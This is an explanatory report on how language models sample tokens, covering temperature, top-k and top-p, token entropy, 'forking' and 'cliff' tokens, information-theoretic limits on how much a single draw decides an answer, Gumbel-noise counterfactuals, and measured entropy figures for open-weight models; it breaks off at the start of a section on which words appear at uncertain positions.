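# Token entropy in trained language models and how much the sampler decides

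## How a language model picks its next word

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words, and the model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. A separate and much simpler piece of code, the sampler, picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude build their replies from thousands of these draws.

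Because the sampler draws each token at random, two runs of one model on the same prompt can end differently, with one solving a maths problem that the other gets wrong. Is the network or the sampler responsible for the difference?

### The loop

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Billy woke up in a" to show how much one word can change a story. The story that follows "hotel" will differ from the one that follows "spaceship".

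The network first condenses the prompt into a single long list of numbers. It holds a list of the same length for every token in the vocabulary, and by multiplying the two lists together it gets one score per token, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

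$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, with invented logits of 3.0 for "hotel", 2.4 for "hospital", 1.2 for "field" and 0 for "spaceship". The exponentials are 20.1, 11.0, 3.3 and 1, which add up to 35.4, so "hotel" gets 56.7%, "hospital" 31.1%, "field" 9.4% and "spaceship" 2.8%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all four would not change them.

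Now the draw. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. "Hotel" owns the line from 0 to 0.567 and "hospital" the stretch from there to 0.878. If the computer's random number is 0.60, the dart hits "hospital". (Real systems often add random noise to each score and take the highest total instead. With the right kind of noise the probabilities come out exactly the same.)

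The sampler appends "hospital" to the text. The network then computes new scores from "Billy woke up in a hospital", and the process repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

For a given text and set of trained weights, the logits are in principle fixed, although rounding on real hardware can change them slightly. The intended randomness comes only from the random number used to pick a token. As Aboulalaâ points out, that number carries no information about language; the network has already set each token's probability. But the chosen token becomes part of the input for every later step, so the random number can still affect what the network computes next.

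### Temperature, top-k and top-p

The sampler doesn't have to draw tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. The simplest alternative is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, known as the greedy token. Text made this way tends to be flat and to fall into repetitive loops. Taking the most probable token at each step also doesn't guarantee the most probable text overall, because a slightly less likely token now may lead to much likelier tokens later.

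Temperature is the usual control. The sampler divides every logit by a number $T$ before applying softmax. A $T$ below 1 widens the gaps between scores and so favours the leaders, while a $T$ above 1 narrows the gaps. Dividing by zero is impossible, so by convention temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which is also where the probabilities head as $T$ shrinks. For Billy, dividing by 0.6 turns the scores 3.0, 2.4, 1.2 and 0 into 5, 4, 2 and 0:

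| Next token | Logit | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hotel | 3.0 | 100% | 70.2% | 56.7% |
| hospital | 2.4 | 0% | 25.8% | 31.1% |
| field | 1.2 | 0% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| spaceship | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The random number 0.60 gave "hospital" at temperature 1, but it gives "hotel" at temperature 0.6 because the first piece of the line, which belongs to "hotel", now extends to 0.702. The network performs the same computation at both temperatures.

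Temperature never removes a token altogether. If the implausible tail of the vocabulary holds 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token reply is almost certain to include at least one token from it, and the network will then continue from that token as it would from any other. Samplers therefore often remove this tail before drawing a token. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With $k = 2$ at temperature 1, "hotel" rises to 64.6% and "hospital" to 35.4%. A fixed $k$ doesn't suit every position, because some have one sensible continuation and others have fifty. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, adapts to each position by keeping the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold $p$, often between 0.9 and 0.95.

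Samplers usually apply temperature first, then truncation. According to Aboulalaâ, the documentation from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models, gives a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Under those settings, "hotel" and "hospital" together have 96% of the probability, which is above the top-p threshold, so the sampler drops the other two words and picks between these with probabilities of 73% and 27%. The spaceship story, which would appear about once in 35 runs at temperature 1, now never appears.

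Recommended temperatures vary by developer. In *Cliff Tokens*, a study of where mathematical reasoning goes wrong, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed the providers' advice and used 0.6 for Meta's Llama-3 models, 0.7 for Alibaba's Qwen3 (with its thinking mode off) and 1.0 for Google's Gemma-3. Some closed models no longer let users choose their sampling settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values return an error. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5 nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only 1. These systems still use a sampler to draw tokens, but users cannot adjust it.

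Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) argue in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. That seems right as a description of the text produced. But the weights stay the same, so to separate the network's effect from the sampler's, it is cleaner to count temperature and truncation as part of the sampler.

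### Token entropy

Some draws are wide open and others are formalities. After "The capital of France is" almost all the probability sits on one token; after "The story begins with" it spreads over a great many. The standard measure of this spread is token entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\,\ln P(v)$$

Entropy here is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One bit, the unit for base-2 logarithms, is 0.693 nats. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely.

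A 50/50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or exactly one bit. A 60/40 choice has only slightly less, about 0.67, and an even choice among ten tokens has 2.30. An entropy of 0.01 nats means that the top token has about 99.9% of the probability. Ko and colleagues treat a position as near-deterministic below 0.0561 nats, the entropy of a 99/1 split. Billy's four tokens have an entropy of 1.01 nats at temperature 1 and 0.74 at temperature 0.6, so an entropy figure means little without the temperature. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which for Billy is 2.7 at temperature 1 and 2.1 at temperature 0.6.

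Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy belongs to a position in the text, not to the word that fills it. The same word can be almost certain in one sentence and unlikely in another. Entropy is only a rough guide to how often the sampler departs from the greedy token. If one token has a probability of 85% and five others have 3% each, the entropy is about 0.66 nats, nearly the same as for a 60/40 split. Yet the sampler picks a token other than the greedy one 15% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second.

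Small uncertainties add up over a long text. If the top token has a 99% chance at every step of a 500-token reply, the sampler will take the top token every time in fewer than one run in 150. Two long runs will therefore nearly always differ somewhere, even when each single draw looks nearly certain, so we can infer very little from a difference in wording alone.

### Post-training, reasoning and agents

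A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers then post-train it to make it useful. Supervised fine-tuning uses example inputs with known good outputs, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. Preference training uses comparisons between outputs, either to train a reward model that imitates human judgements or to train the language model directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and programming, the model produces attempts, a program checks whether each one is correct, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely.

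Reward-based post-training often includes a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. In that case the ideal result has a simple form. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving the whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, then the trained model's probability is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

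where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The starting probabilities survive, multiplied up where the reward is high and down where it is low. Take two responses that start out equally likely and whose rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with $\beta = 0.2$ about 148 times. The post-trained model still hands a distribution to a sampler, but training may have settled much of the matter before the sampler gets to it.

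Many current models reason in writing before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought. The model draws this reasoning one token at a time, like any other text, and the answer then depends on it. In an example from Bigelow and colleagues, a model is asked who the British head of state is and starts by noting the current year. A draw of "2021" leads to Queen Elizabeth and a draw of "2024" to King Charles. The name is close to certain by the time the model reaches it, so someone who looked only at the probabilities of the final words would not see that the answer was still open when the model drew the year.

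An agent is a model with instructions and a set of tools, such as a web search or a command line. Some of the tokens it produces form a request to use a tool. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the reasoning, tool calls and results. An unlucky draw can do more harm in an agent's run, for example by deleting a file, than in a chat reply, where it only affects the text and the model may still correct it.

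### What would count as an answer

Aboulalaâ holds that identical prompts give different outputs because two independent simulations of the same random process differ, not because the model "reasons differently". With fixed weights and an identical prompt, this is true almost by definition, since the runs can differ only in their random draws. But it doesn't explain how much the draws could vary, which depends on the probabilities the network assigned.

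Herbold and Lemmerich picture all possible outputs as a tree. Each branching point is the text so far, each branch is a possible next token with its probability, and a run is one path from the root to a tip. Asked for the capital of Scotland, a model might produce "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh", or, occasionally, "Glasgow". These are three different outcomes by exact wording, but the first two give the same answer. If only the answer counts, how much the sampler mattered depends on how many paths lead to Glasgow and where they split off. The analyst has to choose whether to compare wording or answers before measuring anything. For this report, the most important comparison is between final answers, or between final actions for an agent.

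### Two meanings of "forking token"

Researchers often call the places where a text could go either way "forking tokens". They use the phrase for two different properties.

Wang and colleagues define a forking token as one drawn at high entropy, with a threshold of 0.672 nats, about the entropy of a 60/40 choice. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" often qualify. Bigelow and colleagues define it as a token whose replacement by another probable token would lead to a very different outcome. The two definitions may not pick out the same tokens, because the first depends on the distribution before the draw and the second on where the text ends up. Some authors nevertheless come close to treating them as one. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes high-entropy moments as often corresponding to "critical forks" that shape the rest of the reasoning.

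A token can easily have high entropy without affecting the answer. A model may be equally likely to begin with "The capital of Scotland is" or "It is", and still answer Edinburgh every time. Bigelow and colleagues themselves expect most of the likely alternatives at any point to change only the surface of the text. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It identifies the tokens used to plan a solution and reports that most of them have high entropy, but that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. Many of the rest only vary the phrasing or the details of a calculation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a token that isn't used for planning can still introduce an arithmetic error.

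Conversely, a low-entropy choice can still change the answer. If "2024" has 95% of the probability and "2021" has 5%, the entropy is about 0.2 nats, far below the 0.672 threshold, but one run in twenty picks "2021" and ends up with the wrong monarch.

Ko and colleagues measure a token's effect on success separately from its entropy. At each position in a solution, they have the model finish the problem 64 times. Each completion is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that reach the right answer is the success probability. They call a token a cliff token if the success probability drops sharply when it is added. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B is factoring 1,092 and writes a second 7 where a 3 belongs, after which most continuations end in a wrong answer. They then check the entropy and find cliffs at both uncertain and near-certain positions. Some of the near-certain cliffs are probably noise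 from using only 64 rollouts, because nearly all rollouts from just before a 99% token already include that token, so adding it should hardly change the success probability.

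## What theory says about the most a draw can decide

Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its runs. The entropy of the outcome, counted only as right or wrong, is 0.97 bits. The sampler may draw thousands of tokens in a run, but together they carry only 0.97 bits of information about whether the answer is right. The rest of their randomness affects the wording or the choice between equally good approaches. Simple calculations show how the 0.97 bits are divided among the tokens and how much any one token can change the odds of a right answer.

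### Dividing the outcome's entropy among the tokens

Let $O$ be the outcome and $X_1, \dots, X_n$ the tokens, with end markers padding the shorter replies to equal length. Assume that the full text fixes the outcome, as when a program reads off the final answer. Before the first draw the uncertainty about the outcome is $H(O)$, and after the last draw it is zero. The average amount that draw $t$ removes is the mutual information between the outcome and that token, given the text so far:

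$$I(O; X_t \mid X_{<t}) = H(O \mid X_{<t}) - H(O \mid X_{\le t})$$

Adding these up over all positions cancels every intermediate term and leaves

$$H(O) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(O; X_t \mid X_{<t})$$

This is the standard chain rule of information theory. The application to sampled tokens and a final outcome is this report's own, and so are the worked examples below. A particular draw can increase uncertainty about the outcome, for instance when an unexpected "wait" reopens a settled question, but on average draws do not increase it.

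Mutual information is symmetric, so each term also equals $H(X_t \mid X_{<t}) - H(X_t \mid X_{<t}, O)$. The subtracted entropy cannot be negative, so a draw gives, on average, no more information about the outcome than the expected token entropy at its position.

"Expected" here means averaged over all the prefixes a run might have reached. Herbold and Lemmerich show why this matters using a prompt where nearly half the replies begin with "foo" and nearly half with "bar". The entropies along a "foo" reply don't reflect anything that could have followed "bar".

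Now suppose a model first chooses between "So" and "Thus" with equal probability, then makes a 90/10 choice that alone determines the answer. The first choice has 1 bit of entropy and the second has 0.469 bits, so the text has 1.469 bits in total. The answer has only 0.469 bits, all from the second choice. Anyone who assumed that the token with the highest entropy was the decisive one would therefore pick the wrong token.

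The same bound applies to nearly forced tokens. A choice between two options with probabilities of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so it takes at least 13 such choices to produce one bit of uncertainty about the outcome. The bound limits only the average effect, so the 1% option can still ruin the answer in the one run in a hundred where the sampler draws it.

A 1,000-token reply with an average token entropy of 0.3 nats has a text entropy of 300 nats, or 433 bits, while a right-or-wrong outcome has an entropy of at most one bit. The branching factor, which is the exponential of the average token entropy, therefore mostly counts different ways of writing. The outcome may depend on a single draw or on hundreds, and the bound doesn't show which.

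The decomposition credits each draw with how much it reduces uncertainty about the outcome when it is made. Suppose a model picks two random digits and reports whether their sum is even. The first digit gets no credit because the answer is still 50/50 after it, and the second gets the whole bit. Zero is the right figure for a question about the sampler because redrawing the first digit and everything after it leaves the odds unchanged, even though changing only the first digit would often flip the answer.

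Connectives such as "So" sometimes matter. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) use a list of 71 connectives, plus formatting tokens, to split the entropy at each position exactly into three parts: uncertainty about whether one of these comes next, which one it would be, and which content word would come otherwise. In an example they construct, a position between two thoughts has higher total entropy than one in the middle of a calculation, but only 0.08 nats of uncertainty about content, compared with 1.34 nats.

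They also measured a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and found that its choice of connective, such as "but" or "so", carried 0.81 nats (1.16 bits) of information about the next content word. That word may be only a matter of phrasing, so this figure doesn't measure how much the connective affects the answer.

*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound, that a reasoning step's information about the answer is at most the step's entropy, and uses it to justify deleting low-entropy steps. But this information is only what the step adds when all the other steps are known, including later ones. If a model writes "the year is 2024" and then "so the monarch is Charles", the first step adds nothing once the second is known, even though the draw of the year decided the answer. A low value therefore can't show that a draw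 was unimportant.

A step can have low entropy and still be necessary. A line of arithmetic that appears in every run has zero entropy and explains none of the difference between runs, but the model might not reach the answer without it.

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) applies the same chain rule to a network's internal representations and derives a minimum error rate from the result. The sum in that paper measures how much information the representations contain about the correct answer, not how much the draws decide.

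The outcome's entropy has two more terms when the model's own tokens don't fully determine the outcome. If a person or another model judges the reply and might judge it differently a second time, some uncertainty remains after the last token. In an agent's run, a search engine that returns different pages on different days also adds entropy, without any draw by the sampler.

### Success before and after a token

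Entropy measures how much a draw settles but not in which direction. For that we need the success probability. Let $V(s)$ be the chance that a run ends correctly after prefix $s$. Every run that passes through $s$ must continue with some token $v$, so

$$V(s) = \sum_v P(v \mid s)\, V(sv)$$

The probability of success before a token is drawn is the average of the success probabilities after each option, weighted by how likely each option is. In the monarch example, with "2024" at 95% and "2021" at 5%, the probability of success is 0.95 before the draw. It rises by 0.05 if the sampler draws "2024" and falls by 0.95 if it draws "2021", so the average change, weighted the same way, is zero.

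In reinforcement learning, the change that a token brings is called its advantage. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that advantages average zero when the model draws from its own distribution. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, write any numerical outcome as a starting value plus one change per token. They then replace each change with its average over the possible next tokens, so tokens that were not drawn also inform the estimate. With rough approximations to $V$, this cut the variance of their estimates of how often a detector recognises watermarked text by a median of 36%.

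Two consequences matter here, and neither paper draws them. First, a likely token cannot do much damage. Say a token has probability $p$, success after it is $a$, and average success after the alternatives is $b$. Then the drop it causes is

$$V(s) - a = (1-p)(b-a) \le 1-p$$

A token with probability 0.99 therefore cannot lower the true success rate by more than 0.01, and a drop of 0.3 requires a token with probability 0.7 or less. If a measured drop is larger than the token's probability allows, either the estimate is noisy or the probabilities come from different sampling settings than the rollouts.

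The limit on how much a draw can decide depends on the probability of the token drawn, not on the entropy of the position. At a 99/1 position, the sampler sometimes draws the 1% option, and the probability of success can then fall from 0.99 to zero. Some of the cliffs that Ko and colleagues found at near-certain positions could therefore be real.

The second consequence is that resampling the end of each run cannot change mean accuracy, apart from sampling error. Suppose we generate many runs, cut each at token 200, and let the model finish it again under the same settings. If half the prefixes have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.3, mean accuracy is 60% for both the original and the resampled runs. The same holds if the place of the cut varies, provided the rule for choosing it uses only the text up to that point.

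This no longer holds once we use knowledge of how the runs ended. A checker can then raise accuracy by picking out the failures for the model to redo. Accuracy rises from 60% to 84% if the model redoes them from the beginning, but only to 75% if it keeps the first 200 tokens of each failed run, because failures come disproportionately from poor prefixes.

Changing the sampler's settings can also change the average accuracy. If the sampler always chose the most likely token for the year, "2024", accuracy would rise from 95% to 100%. An experiment that resamples at a lower temperature therefore combines the effect of drawing again with the effect of changing the temperature.

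### Small chances over a long text

The variance of the outcome can also be divided among tokens. If a correct run scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the final score is the initial success probability plus every later change in that probability. Each change averages zero given what came before, so the variances of the changes add up to the variance of the score. *CreditFilter* (2026), a method for weighting tokens in reinforcement learning, calls each token's contribution its "forking value" (another sense of "forking") and proves that the sum of these values, averaged over runs, equals the variance of the reward. The sum for a single run can differ.

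With a success rate of 50%, the variance of the outcome is 0.25. A single coin flip that decided the outcome would account for all of it. So would 25 draws that each move the chance of success up or down by 10 percentage points, or 2,500 draws that each move it by one point. The outcome can therefore be highly uncertain even when no single token in the text has much effect on it.

Small chances of error can also accumulate over many draws. If each token in a 1,000-token solution has a 0.1% chance of being an error that ruins the answer, the chance of avoiding every such error is $0.999^{1000}$, or 36.8%. Whether a particular token is such an error has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits, but whether the whole solution succeeds has an entropy of 0.95 bits.

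In this example, the chance of success starts at 37%. It rises to 100% in a run that succeeds, by at most a tenth of a percentage point per token, but falls to zero at a single token in a run that fails. A search for turning points would therefore find them only in the failed runs, although the successful runs depend just as much on the draws.

The calculation depends heavily on the sampler's settings. Suppose that each position has two options, the right token and the slip. At temperature 0.6, the chance of a slip falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, and 99% of the runs succeed. With a top-p of 0.95, the sampler never picks the slip, because the right token alone passes the threshold.

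Success also depends on how often the model recovers from its errors. If it corrects nine in ten, success at temperature 1 is 90% after 1,000 tokens but falls back to 37% after 10,000. Real errors don't come at a constant rate, so these figures don't predict how any particular model will do. But they show that a low error rate per token isn't enough to determine how much the draws decide, which also depends on the length of the text and the recovery rate.

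### Holding the noise fixed

So far the calculations have dealt with averages over many runs. To ask what would have happened in one particular run, we need to separate its luck from the network's computation. The Gumbel-max construction does this by adding an independent random number to each token's score and choosing the highest total:

$$X_t = \arg\max_v \left( \frac{z_v}{T} + G_v \right), \qquad G_v = -\ln(-\ln U_v)$$

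Here $z_v$ is the logit, $T$ is the temperature, and $U_v$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise $G_v$ follows the Gumbel distribution and falls between about −1.1 and 3.0 in 90% of draws.

It reproduces softmax exactly. Write $y_v$ for $z_v/T$. For token $v$ to win with a total of $x$, its own total must land at $x$ and all the others must fall below it. Multiplying those probabilities and adding up over every possible $x$ gives

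$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{y_v - x} \exp\!\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_u e^{y_u}\Big)\, dx = \frac{e^{y_v}}{\sum_u e^{y_u}}$$

The next table shows the four words that might follow "Billy woke up in a", with invented noise added to each at temperature 1. Only the network changes in the middle column, and only the noise changes in the last.

| Next token | Original network, noise A | Another network, noise A | Original network, noise B |
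|---|---|---|---|
| hotel | 3.0 − 0.3 = 2.7 | 4.5 − 0.3 = **4.2** | 3.0 + 0.4 = 3.4 |
| hospital | 2.4 + 0.9 = **3.3** | 2.4 + 0.9 = 3.3 | 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2 |
| field | 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 |
| spaceship | 0 + 1.4 = 1.4 | −3.0 + 1.4 = −1.6 | 0 + 3.6 = **3.6** |

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that the whole text is deterministic once the noise is fixed. They count temperature and truncation as part of the network's computation, not the sampler's. For a single network and prompt, all the variation in the text therefore comes from the noise, so measuring the noise's share is not useful. The size of $H(O)$ is more informative, as is comparing networks, which bears on how specifically each one controls the result.

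Ravfogel and colleagues made such comparisons, including for existing texts whose noise nobody had recorded. At each position, they draw a plausible winning total for the token that actually appears, draw lower totals for all the others, and subtract the logits to get noise that would have produced the text. Reusing this noise in a modified network gives one version of what that network would have written.

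One test used GPT2-XL, an older model, with an edit meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. The edited model regenerated 75 sentences in which the original had placed the museum in Paris, using the same noise. Of the new sentences, 54.6% named Rome and the rest still named Paris. Other details often changed too, such as the museum's founding date, which was 1308 in one sentence and 1108 in its counterpart. This happens partly because small differences in wording build up quickly.

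In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, loses its treasure and ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh sampling noise, the plot diverged after a few words. When they reused the original noise, the text stayed the same for a while, until Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back.

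The noise was the same, so that happier ending came from the new name rather than from luck. The name changed the network's probabilities just enough for the sampler to pick different tokens. This is only one story, but Chatzi and colleagues also replaced single tokens in replies to 2,000 user questions, with two replacements per reply. In both models they tested, reusing the noise kept the rest of the reply closer to the original wording than fresh noise did.

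To reuse the noise, Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every step, because each position needs its own noise and setting the same random seed is not enough. Even then, the match weakens if the new text gains or loses a word. The noise that helped to choose a verb may now apply to the noun beside it, and from there on the reused noise is much like fresh noise.

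Both papers acknowledge a deeper difficulty. Different ways of drawing can give identical probabilities and still imply different answers about which token would have been drawn if the probabilities had changed. Take three tokens A, B and C with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, laid out in that order on the dartboard line from 0 to 1. A dart at 0.69 hits B. If the probabilities change to 10%, 55% and 35%, the same dart hits C, even though B has gained proportionally more than C. This can't happen with Gumbel noise, because the token that won before wins again unless a rival's probability has risen relative to its own.

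That property, known as counterfactual stability, is appealing, but it is only one way to define "the same luck". *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that a counterfactual of this kind always raises the probability of the token that actually appeared, which favours outputs that resemble the original. Chatzi and colleagues add that top-k and top-p can break the property, and that other constructions also satisfy it.

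When two texts agree under shared noise, part of the agreement may come from the construction. Estimates from many fresh rollouts avoid this problem, because darts and Gumbel noise give exactly the same outcome distribution.

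## Measurements of how uncertain models are at each token

Random sampling can affect the choice of token only to the extent that the model spreads probability over more than one. Researchers can measure this spread in open-weight models by generating text, saving the next-token distribution at every position and computing its entropy. In the models they have tested, one token has nearly all the probability at most positions, and several are plausible at the rest.

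### A million tokens of mathematical reasoning

Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote while working on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. The model's thinking mode was on, so it reasoned at length before each answer. The temperature was 1, so the entropies are those of the network's unmodified probabilities.

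Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 nats at only 20%.

If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.01 nats means odds of about 760 to 1 on the more likely one, and 0.672 nats means odds of about 3 to 2. Spreading the remaining probability over more tokens would raise the entropy, so the two-token case gives the lowest probability the top token can have at each of these entropies. The top token therefore has at least 99.87% of the probability when the entropy is below 0.01 nats, and at least 60% when it is below 0.672 nats. An entropy above 0.672 nats doesn't guarantee that the top token has less than 60%, because the entropy can be just as high when one token is very likely and the remaining probability is spread over many others.

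Wang and colleagues set the threshold for a high-entropy token at the 80th percentile of their sample, which was 0.672 nats. The 20% figure therefore follows from their choice of threshold.

In 1,000 tokens of this text, about 506 would be in the near-certain half. Across those 506 positions, a sampler at temperature 1 would choose a token other than the most likely one less than once in total, on average.

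### How often the sampler leaves the top choice

Entropy describes the token probabilities before sampling. In their study of cliff tokens, Ko and colleagues also tallied which tokens the sampler picked. They used seven instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K (school arithmetic), 100 from MATH500 (harder mathematics) and all 30 from AIME 2025.

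The table gives the share of all tokens that were greedy picks at near-certain positions (entropy below 0.056 nats, the value for a 99/1 split), greedy picks at less certain positions, and non-greedy picks.

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Greedy, near-certain | Greedy, less certain | Not greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 0.80 | 69.1% | 27.8% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7 | 0.80 | 73.9% | 23.6% | 2.5% |
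| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.80 | 64.3% | 32.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 0.90 | 66.8% | 28.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 | 0.90 | 73.5% | 22.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.6 | 0.90 | 74.3% | 22.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0 | 0.95 | 77.6% | 19.7% | 2.7% |

In a 1,000-token answer, the sampler would therefore pick something other than the most likely token between 25 and 48 times. The other 950 or more tokens are the ones greedy decoding would have picked after the same preceding text. The full answer can still differ from the greedy answer in more than 5% of its tokens, because the preceding text is different after the first departure.

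Even at the positions where the model was less certain, the sampler chose the top token 85 to 90% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, for example, 27.8% of all tokens were top tokens chosen at these positions, and 3.1% were other tokens chosen there.

These counts depend on the sampler's settings as well as the network. Under the Qwen3 settings, temperature changes a 73/27 split between two tokens to about 80/20. The more likely token then reaches the top-p threshold alone, so truncation removes the other. For the Llama models, this happens when the split before temperature is applied is about 79/21, and for Gemma only when it is 95/5. The Qwen3 and Gemma settings also include a top-k of 20 and 64 respectively, which rarely matters when two tokens hold nearly all the probability. With temperature 1 and no truncation, the Qwen3 and Llama models would more often choose a token other than the most likely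 one.

But the sampling settings don't explain the differences between models. Gemma-3-4B had the highest temperature and the loosest top-p, yet it departed from the top choice less often than every other model except Qwen3-4B. There is also no consistent pattern by size. Departures were more common in larger Llama models, but among the Qwen3 models, the middle-sized model had the fewest.

The share of near-certain tokens also depends on the entropy threshold. If the threshold is the entropy of a 90/10 split, 76 to 86% of tokens are near-certain greedy picks, and if it is the entropy of a 99.9/0.1 split, 52 to 70% are. The number of departures from the greedy pick hardly changes, because it depends on which tokens the sampler drew.

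Ko and colleagues found that 62% of Qwen3-8B's tokens fell below their strictest threshold, about 0.008 nats. This can be roughly compared with the AIME count for the same model, where Wang and colleagues found 51% of tokens below 0.01 nats. Ko and colleagues turned thinking mode off, used mostly easier problems, and sampled at a lower temperature with truncation. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

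Ko and colleagues caution that their results come from small models doing mathematics, and that larger models, longer reasoning and other subjects may differ.

### Larger models and other kinds of text

Larger reasoning models show the same skew. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), Guan, Li and colleagues analysed 45.9 million tokens from three models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. When they sorted the tokens by entropy, the lowest 60% contributed almost nothing to the total.

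*Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* reports the entropy of the most uncertain 0.5% of tokens in two large collections of model-written mathematical solutions. These tokens have an entropy of at least 1.55 nats in one collection and 1.60 nats in the other. Both thresholds are close to the entropy of an even choice among five tokens.

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) measured token entropy in code by having OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next write the same seven graphics-chip operations in six programming languages and formats. For gpt-oss-120b, mean token entropy ranged from 0.058 in CUDA, Nvidia's language, to 0.099 in the TVM IR format. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, it ranged from 0.101 to 0.160.

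Because entropy can't be negative, a low mean limits how many positions can have high entropy. With a mean of 0.058, at most 9% of positions can exceed 0.672 nats. With a mean of 0.160, the limit is 24%. The proportion of high-entropy tokens in the larger model's CUDA code must therefore be less than half that in Qwen3-8B's AIME reasoning. The difference may be due more to the task being code than to model size, since the two measurements differ in both.

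Mathematics and code are probably among the more predictable things a model writes. *WaterMod* (2025), a watermarking study, compared average token entropy across tasks because a watermark needs positions with several plausible tokens. Entropy was lower for school mathematics and short Python programs than for continuations of ordinary web text. Most of the detailed counts come from mathematics, so they may understate the token entropy of a typical chat reply.

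There is little evidence on conversation. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) tested four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that invite common misconceptions. In every model, at least 10% of tokens had zero entropy. About 90% of tokens were almost deterministic in the DeepSeek model, while the Llama and Gemma models sometimes had strong competition between tokens. Results from models this small are a poor guide to current assistants.

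For fiction, *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured surprise, or how improbable the words of a story are under a model's predictions. The models' own continuations had far lower surprise than those of professional writers, and instruction tuning widened the gap in most cases. When a model samples at temperature 1, the average surprise of its own text equals its average token entropy, so the result suggests that models write stories with less uncertainty than a human-written story would present to them. The paper gives no histogram, though, and the distribution of entropy in fiction may well have a different shape from that in mathematics. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* says its method may work less well for open-ended writing, where uncertainty could be spread more evenly.

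Some tokens also become almost perfectly predictable when models read existing text with a long enough context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports a peak near zero entropy that appears as the models see more of the preceding text. This may partly explain why long chains of reasoning, which keep returning to the same numbers and phrases, have so many near-certain tokens.

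All the models named here have open weights, so the figures above don't show whether the leading closed models are more or less certain at each token.

### Which words appear at uncertain positions

Researchers disagree about what a model tends to write when it is uncertain.

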